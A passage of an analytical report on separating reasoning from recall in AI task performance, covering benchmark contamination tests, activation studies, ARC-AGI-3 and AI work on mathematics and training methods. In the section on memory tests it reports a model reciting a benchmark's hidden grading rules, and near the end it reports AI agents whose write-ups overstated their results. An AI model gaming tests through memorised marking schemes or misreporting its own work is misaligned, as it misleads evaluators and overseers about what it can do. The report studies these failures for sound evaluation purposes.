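The difference in quality standards explains a good part of the gap between the MIT study and GDPval. In the MIT data, raising the standard from minimally sufficient to average quality lowers the success rate by about ten points. GDPval's standard is probably higher still, because its experts compared each answer with a real piece of work by an experienced professional, while the MIT judges compared answers with their idea of an average worker.

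GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI work with a professional's, so the standard of comparison can't explain the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%. The evidence that task length explains it is weak. In the MIT study, success falls by only about 6.6 points when tasks are ten times longer, and on the Remote Labor Index it doesn't fall at all as projects take people longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that AI systems still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours.

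The most likely explanation is that the index and GDPval cover different kinds of work. Many projects in the index involve video, sound or 3D models, and the AI has to operate specialised software and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong. GDPval also includes some visual work, but more of its tasks involve writing and calculation. So although the index is a good test of remote freelance work, it is a poor guide to how much of a tax office's work AI can complete.

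Screening raises the MIT figure. The researchers removed tasks on which a language model would save little time, and used GPT-5 to reject any version of a task that needed more than text. Both steps are sensible in a study of what language models can do with text, but an estimate of the share of all work has to include the excluded tasks, mostly under N.

All three studies also start by giving the AI most of the information it needs. In an office, finding that information is often a large part of the job. A bookkeeper may spend an hour chasing a missing receipt and ten minutes entering it. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their short scenarios leave out work that depends on opening files or going back and forth with other people. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as performing at or above the level of human experts, but limited the claim to "well-specified tasks".

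The three results cover different kinds of work, so averaging them would be a mistake. The MIT success rates suit tasks that are mainly writing and advice. They should be adjusted for newer models and shown alongside the rates under the stricter standard. GDPval suits finished office documents, and the Remote Labor Index suits design and media projects. An estimate can apply each rate to the tasks it fits, using the task weights. Work that fits none of them, such as a day of meetings, has no measured success rate, so the estimate has to use a wide range.

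### Why use is a poor guide to ability

Surveys of AI use look like a cheaper way to get the same number. The best one for this purpose, reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), asked nearly 14,000 US workers about individual tasks between August 2025 and May 2026. It showed each worker the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they regularly used AI for.

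The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' summary column of the same title, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), gives the results. AI use was highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3% of the people who do this work), followed by preparing research reports (60.7%) and analysing data to find trends (57.5%). Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or to collect samples from patients. More than 40% of activities had a usage rate above 20%, but fewer than 3% had a rate above 50%.

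These percentages count the people who use AI for a task, so they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds. A worker who asks for a draft and then rewrites half of it is using AI for the task, but in the MIT study that draft would score between 4 and 6 and not count toward R + M. Many people may also not use AI for tasks it can do. About 39% of the people who prepare research reports don't use AI to prepare them, although the same systems are available to most of them.

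Researchers have tried to predict where AI will be used with exposure scores, which rate how much AI could affect each occupation or task. Bick and colleagues found that these scores explain 5% to 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score, and 7% to 44% across tasks. The scores imply that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants should be using AI, but only 16.8% do. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in such work as reasons for the gap. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use AI, roughly double the prediction, presumably for planning and messages.

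Use also depends on experience. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and some workers use it for more tasks than others who do similar work. Use can therefore keep rising for years as people learn what to do with AI systems, even if the systems never improve. Anyone who treated use as a measure of R + M would mistake this learning for progress in AI.

Records of conversations with AI systems also usually don't show the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues found that a classification of ChatGPT conversations had put more than 15% of them under "Edit written materials or documents", though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. A lawyer editing a contract and a scientist editing a paper are both counted there, even though they are doing parts of different tasks. Measures based on Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot conversations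 also correlate weakly with each other and with the survey, below 0.4 for every pair.

### A good answer can come from either route

None of these success rates constrains $a_i$. Mertens and colleagues mention that their judges saw only the final output, not the process behind it, and treat this as a possible source of noise. It is a much bigger limitation for separating R from M, because if R + M is 60%, R could be anything from zero to 60%. GDPval's experts and the evaluators of freelance projects also judge only finished work.

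In the MIT study, larger models beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Models may do many short tasks by recall, since Zhou and colleagues found that size mainly adds knowledge. Mertens and colleagues suggest instead that long tasks need extra training in how to combine the parts. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

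The waiter's bills and the training programme show that success rates don't measure how much a model reasoned and how much it recalled. GPT-5 made up the diners' orders, so the models are very unlikely to have stored the three totals, and getting them right takes a series of steps that depend on who ate what. But companies have published many training programmes for supervisors, and a model could take a standard outline and put in the firm's budget and shifts. Or it could notice that the limit on time away from the job rules out the usual week-long course, and redesign the programme around that. A judge who sees only the finished plan could give it a 7 either way.

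## Testing whether a correct answer came from memory

Researchers can separate recall from reasoning by changing the question so that a remembered answer no longer helps, checking whether the model has memorized the question, or measuring activity inside the network. Nearly all of this research uses exam questions, coding problems and short texts. The methods could be adapted to office tasks, but the percentages from this research don't apply to those tasks.

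### Fresh questions of the same kind

The simplest test is to write new questions that resemble a benchmark's existing ones and see whether the model does worse on them. The school word problems in GSM8K have been public for years, so models may have been trained on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems in the same style and of similar complexity. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems, while the accuracy of the leading models of the time hardly fell.

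Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger drops in accuracy on new problems, but this likelihood explained only about a third of the variation in the drops. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, for example by training on similar questions or by releasing whichever version scores best. Many of the models with large drops could still solve new problems.

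Fresh questions can also help identify answers that are too accurate to have been worked out from the data given. *Reasoning or Recall?* tested four models on tables of values from mathematical functions, without the formulas. The models had to estimate quantities such as a function's integral or its lowest point, without running code. On standard test functions, some answers matched the true value to several decimal places, which was more precision than so few data points could justify. No answers matched this closely on a new function written for the study. A forecast of a company's past sales that matched the published figure to the dollar would be suspicious for the same reason.

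### Matched variants

New questions may be harder than the old ones. Matched variants reduce this risk because each is a slightly changed version of an existing question, so every original has its own comparison. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) cites an early example from MIT, in which Wu and colleagues altered tasks in areas such as coding and chess. The altered tasks required the same kind of reasoning but were less likely to resemble anything in the training text.

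Small changes to a task can still lower recent models' scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly changed. In benchmarks of this kind, a change can be as minor as requiring lower-case filenames. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

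Sánchez Salido and colleagues wanted a variant that would work for multiple-choice questions on any subject, so they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. For a question about the largest planet, the options might now be Mars, Venus, Saturn and "None of the other answers". A model that has only learned to associate the question with "Jupiter" no longer has that option to choose.

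The researchers tested 16 models this way on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on 950 university entrance questions that had never been public. The table gives some of the results for MMLU in English. The last column gives the fall as a percentage of the original accuracy, as the researchers report it.

| Model | Original | Changed option | Relative fall |
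|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The average relative fall was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. The larger fall on public questions is consistent with some contamination. The two models with the smallest falls in the table are reasoning models. Translation is another check, because a model is less likely to have seen a question in a second language. The 2025 paper treated small differences between English and Spanish as signs of memory, but *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) describes them as minimal. Minimal differences make word-for-word memory a less likely explanation for most of the fall.

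GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% that random guessing would give with four options, so it must have avoided the new option. The researchers point out that exams often include "none of the others" but rarely make it the correct answer. A model that has learned this pattern could work out the right answer, fail to find it among the options, and choose the nearest one.

A correct choice doesn't prove that the model reasoned, either. A model that has memorized "Jupiter" as the answer can choose "None of the other answers" because Jupiter isn't listed. The test is therefore good for measuring how much a model depends on a familiar option being present, but its percentages are poor estimates of M, the share of work done by recall.

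### Fictitious settings

Another approach keeps the task but changes the facts it is about. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared twelve questions about each. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, using rules to keep the new texts coherent. For example, if an article mentioned fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Ten invented versions of each article gave 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with 1,200 real ones.

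An AI agent drafted the questions and rules, but people had to correct nearly half of the question-and-answer pairs. Checking took about two hours per article. Doing the same for contracts or case files would probably take at least as long, since someone would have to check that every clause was still consistent with the others.

On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions. Scores usually fell most, by 7.4 to 15.7 points, on questions that needed inference other than arithmetic or work with dates. Across all questions, including simple lookups and questions the text couldn't answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

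Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions were the real-world answers. The share would have been much larger if the models had ignored the invented text and answered from memory, so familiarity must have helped mostly in some other way. Perhaps models can track familiar people and events more easily, but Tighidet and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

Familiarity still helped when models reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with an adjustable amount of reasoning, scored 3.1 points lower on invented texts than on real ones at the low setting, and about 4.4 points lower at the medium and high settings. On the reasoning questions, a version of the open model OLMo-3 with written reasoning beat a version without it by 15.0 points on real texts and 12.6 on invented ones. The two versions were trained differently, so written reasoning may not explain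 the whole gain, but most of the gain remained on invented texts, whose facts neither version could have known. An answer without written steps didn't necessarily come from recall, since models can reason without writing. The OLMo-3 version without written reasoning still answered 66% of all the questions about invented texts correctly.

### Checking whether a model can reproduce the question

Researchers can also check whether a model has memorized a question, usually by supplying the first part and seeing whether the model writes the rest word for word. In one such test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a public mathematics benchmark, from the first 60% of each.

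*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this method gives the wrong result, using problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 problems appeared after all seven models in the study were released. Given the first 60% of a problem, the models never completed it exactly; given 80%, they did so in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems end with a short request, such as "Find m+n", that a model can guess. Testers should therefore withhold more of the question and check how often models succeed on questions they can't have seen.

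The method can also miss contamination. DeepSeek built some of its small reasoning models from Qwen2.5-Math models, and these showed almost no memory of MATH-500 in Anand's test. They may still have benefited from the data the Qwen models were trained on, so failing to reproduce a question is only weak evidence that a model didn't learn from it.

Reproduction is much stronger evidence when the researchers supply no part of the question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers, and even copied a spelling mistake. Over many runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80.1% of GSM8K.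 DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. About a fifth of its original score came from questions that it could have answered from memory. The true contribution of memory could be smaller, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without recalling them, or larger, because the strict matching may have missed other questions it had memorized.

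A model may also have memorized how an answer will be marked. One programming benchmark includes a task to write four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden test checks that each voice stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, though the task didn't mention them. When solving tasks normally, it referred to apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63, while its predecessor did so in 1 of 63. The model still has to write the harmony, so its success on such a task can come from both reasoning and recall of the marking scheme.

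### Reconstructing medical questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for a link between knowing a question and answering it correctly. They gave twelve models only the answer choices from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write each question. Another AI model judged whether each written question tested the same thing as the original. The best model succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and the weakest on 9.3%.

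On the ordinary multiple-choice test, the models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 14.5 points when they had to answer without seeing the choices. Both results look like the effect of memory.

The study's own checks make that interpretation doubtful. Two AI raters examined 120 of the successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could have been inferred from the choices and textbook knowledge. If the choices are four antibiotics used for pneumonia, for example, anyone with medical training could guess that the question is about treating pneumonia. Neither rater found a reconstruction that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. When the study compared different models on the same question, a model's ability to reconstruct the question no longer predicted whether it would answer correctly.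 The 7.4-point gap therefore probably arises mostly because questions that are easy to guess from their choices are also easier to answer.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. In all six pairs, the larger model's reconstruction rate was lower than usual on questions that it got right and the smaller model got wrong, by an average of 6.5 points. If larger models scored higher because they had memorised more of the test, the rate on those questions should have been higher than usual.

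This is evidence that the larger models' advantage doesn't come from memorised questions, but it is weaker than it may seem. The smaller model failed all of those questions, so they were harder than average, and models generally reconstruct hard questions less often. An unfamiliar question may also depend on a medical fact that the larger model has stored and the smaller one hasn't, so the larger models' extra successes could still belong largely to M.

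### How much memory a drop in accuracy implies

Suppose a model gets 90% of the original questions right and 80% of a set of matched variants. The ten-point drop doesn't mean that memory produced only a tenth of its answers, because the model may have stored answers to questions that it could also have worked out. A simple mixture model, in which some questions have stored answers and the rest don't, gives figures for both possibilities. It rests on four assumptions:

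- A stored answer always makes the model right on the original question.
- A stored answer neither helps nor hurts on the variant.
- The variants are exactly as hard to work out as the originals.
- The model is as good at working out the questions it has stored as the ones it hasn't.

Let $q$ be the fraction of questions with stored answers and $r$ the success rate when the model works out the answer. Accuracy on the originals, $A_o$, and on the variants, $A_v$, is then

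$$A_o = q + (1-q)\,r, \qquad A_v = r.$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{A_o - A_v}{1 - A_v} = \frac{0.90 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.5.$$

So half the questions have stored answers. Out of 100 questions, the model gets all 50 of these right and works out 40 of the other 50, which makes 90 successes. Memory could have produced 50 of the 90:

$$\frac{q}{A_o} = \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 56\%.$$

But the model could have worked out 80% of the stored questions too, or 40 of the 50. It needed memory for only the remaining 10:

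$$\frac{q(1-r)}{A_o} = \frac{A_o - A_v}{A_o} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 11\%.$$

We can't tell from the accuracy figures alone whether the model used reasoning or recall on the 40 questions it could have answered either way. If recall means retrieving a stored answer, the fraction of success that comes from reasoning, $a_i$, could be anywhere between 44% and 89%.

The 11% is more reliable than the 56% because it doesn't depend on the fourth assumption. That assumption may be wrong, since popular questions are probably both easier and more likely to be in the training text. If the model could work out 87.5% of the questions whose answers it had stored but only 50% of the others, the same scores of 90% and 80% would mean it had stored 80% of the answers. Memory could then have produced 89% of its correct answers, rather than 56%, but the model would still have needed memory for only 11%.

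The table applies the simple formulas to published results. The Kimi figures come from the modified programming tasks and the others from MemoReason.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Could have used memory | Needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 46% | 4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 27% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.3% | 76.9% | 8% | 2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 59% | 19% |

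The estimate is 46% for Claude and 8% for Llama, even though their drops differ by only two points. The formula for $q$ divides the drop by the failure rate on the variants, which is 7.7% for Claude and 23.1% for Llama. A small drop can therefore imply many stored answers when a model makes few errors. MemoReason also includes questions whose answers stay the same in the invented text, so a stored answer would still be correct on some variants. The 46% is best treated as an illustration of how sensitive the formula is rather than as a measurement of Claude's memory.

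### Other reasons for a drop

Variants may be harder than the original questions. If extra difficulty caused half of the ten-point drop in the example, the model could have worked out 85% of the originals, and the same formulas imply that it had stored answers to a third of them. Memory could then have produced 37% of the correct answers and would have been necessary for 6%. If extra difficulty caused the whole drop, the scores would provide no evidence of stored answers.

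Testing people on both versions is a good way to check whether the altered questions are just harder. In the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, people did much better on the altered riddles while models did much worse, so extra difficulty can't explain the models' results. Sánchez Salido and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Some of their altered questions may be harder for people too, since ruling out three wrong options takes more knowledge than recognising the right one.

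People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of tasks they understand. Logan's volunteers slowed down when they had to add numbers to new letters, but they could still get the answer by counting. A bookkeeper who has used the same invoice layout for years may make more mistakes with a new one. Similarly, a model that does worse on unfamiliar material may be reasoning on both versions, but more reliably on the familiar one because it is familiar.

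Some drops in accuracy come from a conflict between the question and facts the model has memorized. Tighidet and colleagues tested this by replacing only some of the facts in an article. Accuracy fell as the proportion of invented facts rose towards half, then partly recovered when they replaced all of them. Unfamiliarity alone would have made the fully invented texts the hardest, so mixing real and invented facts seems to cause errors of its own. The mixture model would wrongly count these errors as evidence of stored answers, because it assumes that memory never lowers accuracy on a variant.

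For office tasks, it would therefore be better to invent a whole company than to change one figure in a well-known firm's accounts. A tax question with a false mileage rate would test whether the model trusts the document over its memory, which is useful to know but different from whether it can do the calculation.

Testing with variants can also underestimate recall, because new numbers rule out stored answers but not familiar procedures. In the worked example, 11% is the minimum for recall only if using such procedures counts as reasoning. If it counts as recall, the 80% success rate on the variants could also be largely due to recall.

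### Measuring activity inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure its activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, propose that one direction in the space of these numbers separates reasoning from recall. To find it, they averaged the activations for questions that need reasoning, such as calculating (5+2)×3, and subtracted the average for factual questions, such as naming a capital city:

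$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{memory}}.$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation vector at the end of the question, just before the model answers. A new question's score depends on how far its activations lie along $\mathbf{d}$.

The rank correlation between these scores and GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed was 0.84 in one model and 0.75 in another. Programming tasks scored near the boundary between the two groups, which is consistent with models using both reasoning and recall to solve them. The scores form a gradual scale, so they are at least compatible with treating $a_i$ as a fraction.

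Hong and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether performance would change. Pushing them towards the reasoning side raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of reasoning questions from 24.2% to 33.5%. Pushing them the other way raised its accuracy on memory questions from 41.1% to 48.3%. These experiments are better evidence than the correlations because they show that the direction affects the answers.

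The most useful experiment for attribution compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which puts new numbers into GSM8K's questions. Weakening the reasoning direction hurt accuracy more on these variants than on the originals, and weakening it slightly even improved accuracy on the originals. This would be expected if the models had memorized some of the GSM8K answers. But the experiments used small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions with short answers, so they don't show that the same direction exists in a leading reasoning model.

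*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) tested whether the direction stays the same after further training. It compared two versions of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. One version had received reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In each version, a single direction separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between the two versions' directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A direction measured before such training may therefore be unreliable afterwards, and researchers would have to find it again for each new version.

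Nabi also found that a simple program could sort 96% of the questions correctly based only on which words appeared in them, close to the 99.75% achieved with the activations. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, so much of the apparent difference between reasoning and recall could be a difference in subject. The study covered one small model and didn't test whether changing the direction would change the answers, so it neither confirms nor refutes the steering results of Hong and colleagues.

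Both studies measured activations before the model had answered, so the direction may reflect the type of question rather than how the model will find the answer. A remembered solution to a hard algebra problem could still look like reasoning. A more convincing test would look for a direction that separates original problems the model can reproduce from variants it can't, because the two would share a subject and most of their wording. For most leading models, only the developers could run this test, because outsiders can't see the activations.

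## Testing on problems with no stored answer

Altered exam questions leave some doubt about what a model had stored. A problem that nobody had solved when developers trained the model removes much of that doubt, because the training text can't have contained the answer. A model that solves such a problem may still have recalled the methods, since almost every new result uses older ones.

This argument only works if the answer couldn't have reached the model in some other way. A model with web search might find a solution that someone posted last week, which would count toward L, the share due to lookup. The answer also has to be hard to guess. A model might guess a small whole number by luck, but not a ten-page proof. Unpublished problems are nearly as good as unsolved ones if the people who know the answers have kept them private.

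### Four kinds of novelty

A task can differ from earlier ones only in its numbers, or it can need a new combination of known methods or a method nobody has devised. It can also take place in an unfamiliar environment with no instructions. The table gives an invented example of each, set in an accounting office.

| What is new | Example | What an AI system could still recall |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The usual sales tax return, with this month's sales | The whole procedure |
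| Combination of methods | A client sells half a business and moves abroad in the same month | The rules for each event |
| Method | A client owns a kind of asset that nobody knows how to value | The facts and techniques a new method would build on |
| Environment | The office's new software has no manual and no labels on its buttons | General habits, such as trying each button once |

Under the low value of $a_i$, familiar procedures count as recall, so success in the first row does too. Under the high value, it counts as reasoning. In the other three rows, success is at least partly reasoning under either value. The rows are not in order of difficulty, since a child can work out an unfamiliar toy but most accountants will never invent a valuation method.

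METR (2026) used a similar scale to grade the records in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A record counts as invented if its core idea originated in the contest, as adapted if it significantly modifies existing work, and as imported if it applies a technique directly from a paper or software library. METR also rated the depth of each change, and ranked upgrading a software package or tuning a setting among the shallowest. The contest had a single goal, so a faster time alone wouldn't show which kind of novelty produced it.

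### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests models in unfamiliar environments. It consists of 135 small, handmade turn-based games. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game was solved by at least two people without special training.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the unusual scoring. For each level, the benchmark compares the AI's number of actions, $a$, with the number $h$ taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

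$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as this person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A model could therefore solve every level and still score 25%. OpenAI estimates that even the average human tester would score only about 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reviewed 160 runs by these two models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out why they failed. The models repeatedly mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Breakout. GPT-5.5 wrongly recalled Breakout when it was playing a game about key combinations, and it wasted its moves on that theory.

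A more common failure was to notice what a control did without understanding how to use it to win. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one control rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container first and then dip it to copy the target picture. In another game, it won the first level in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, kept that idea for the second level and got stuck. Winning a level was therefore weak evidence that the model had worked out the rules, even in a game nobody had seen before.

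Scores have risen enormously since then. The table gives results on ARC Prize's standard setup, which aims to treat every company's models alike.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The last figure comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which also gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup that preserves its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the pieces and plan moves. This is what one would expect if it was working the games out.

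Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of the paint game that had defeated Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting general settings like these, though not software built for the benchmark. His position seems right for estimating R. When a model remembers why it pressed a button two minutes ago, that isn't recall in the sense used here, because the information comes from the task and not from training. A setup that discards this information can make a model look worse at reasoning than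 it is.

The other worry is that developers have trained newer models on similar games. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the benchmark and its format became public. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. On one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the same genre of puzzle, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

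When a system states a game's rules before its first move, recall of similar games is the only likely explanation. A benchmark of new problems can therefore lose some of its value once developers know what kind of novelty to expect, even if no games leak. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, had already warned that reasoning performance depended on how well a model's knowledge covered the domain, and that this was creating new forms of contamination.

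I don't think training on similar games explains most of the rise, at least for the best models. The games have different rules, which even a player who knows the genre has to discover. In an earlier test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game using software built by hand for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one with the same kind of help, so genre knowledge evidently didn't carry over that easily. Results from very small networks also suggest that solving new puzzles doesn't take much stored knowledge. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark of static puzzles, a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard without starting from an existing language model.

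### New mathematics

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a proof is hard to guess and experts or software can check it. For SOOHAK, a benchmark from early 2026, 64 mathematicians wrote 439 problems without AI help. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, Gemini 3 Pro solved 30% of the 340 harder problems, GPT-5 26% and Claude Opus 4.5 10%. On a selection of 79 problems, Gemini 3 Pro solved 61%, while five groups of people with mathematical training together solved 51%.

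The other 99 problems contained a contradiction or lacked a necessary assumption, and a model got credit only for pointing out the flaw. No model did this even half the time. Larger models and models that reasoned longer solved more of the sound problems but didn't detect more of the flawed ones. A model that matches a problem to a familiar type and fills in the pattern would tend to overlook a missing assumption, but so would one that reasons carefully and has learned that test questions always have answers. These failures therefore don't show whether the models were matching patterns or reasoning.

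In the second round of a test called First Proof, in June 2026, AI systems had to write full proofs of ten research problems, which experts then graded. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, built around the same model, solved six or seven by letting that model consult other companies' models when it got stuck. The models were especially good at finding obscure references and at trying known techniques over and over. The people who set one problem had thought of the strategy that worked but found it too tedious to carry out.

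That proof needed no idea that the people who posed the problem lacked. It still belongs partly to R, because each step had to fit the problem and nobody had written the steps down. Finding the obscure references was lookup or recall, even if seeing that a theorem applies takes some thought.

In September, OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Liu (2026) explains in *推荐一个全新的Benchmark* that an internal OpenAI model constructed a flow whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time under a smooth outside force, and that the construction came with a version for the proof checker Lean. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the prime numbers that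 had been open since 1859.

The Navier–Stokes result is a good case for separating known technique, new idea and large-scale search, partly because people dispute where the technique came from. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who is at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. Liu notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge also published work on fluid equations, done with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and in November they proved that infinite speeds can occur without any outside force.

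If Buckmaster is right, the strategy came from other people, and OpenAI's system supplied the steps that turned it into a proof. In the table above, that would be closer to applying a known method to a new case than to inventing one. If OpenAI is right, the system may have devised more of the strategy, though it would still have built on decades of published work on fluids. Under either account, no finished proof existed for the system to recall. The dispute matters a lot for who deserves credit and whether this is evidence of inventing methods, but much less for whether any reasoning took place.

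The search was enormous. Live Science puts it at about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours, which would be a century of work for a single agent running without a break. With that many attempts and a reliable way to check them, even a low chance of success per attempt can be enough. If $n$ agents worked independently and each had a chance $p$ of finding a proof, the chance that at least one did would be

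$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 2,000 and $n$ at 10,000, that comes to 99.3%. The agents may well have shared partial results, so this isn't a model of what OpenAI did, but it shows how a problem can be solved even when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed.

Search of this kind can still be reasoning. It even fits the strict definition that Nwadike and colleagues use if each partial result determines what the agents try next. But R depends on $s_i$, the success rate on a task as people normally encounter it. A customer who asks an accountant a question, for example, usually gets one answer that no proof checker has verified. Results from very large searches shouldn't be applied to such tasks.

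### Inventing a training method

Machine learning research can be used to test whether AI systems find new methods, without waiting for them to solve a famous problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which asks an AI agent to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. The first comparison is with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

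The score is the agent's improvement divided by the human method's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same title, found that both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models scored higher but still improved less than the human method, even though they already knew of it. Because they had this stored answer, their results don't test how well they solve a problem without one.

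This is good evidence that the first two models were poor at inventing methods on demand. It is weaker evidence about whether they reasoned, because an agent could get a 15% gain by tuning settings it remembers from other papers, and one that gets 2% may have reasoned sensibly about an idea that didn't work. The human standard is also demanding, because the researchers who invented the technique chose their own problem and published because the idea worked, while other people's failed ideas from the same months mostly went unpublished. It would be useful to know how other human researchers do with the same brief.

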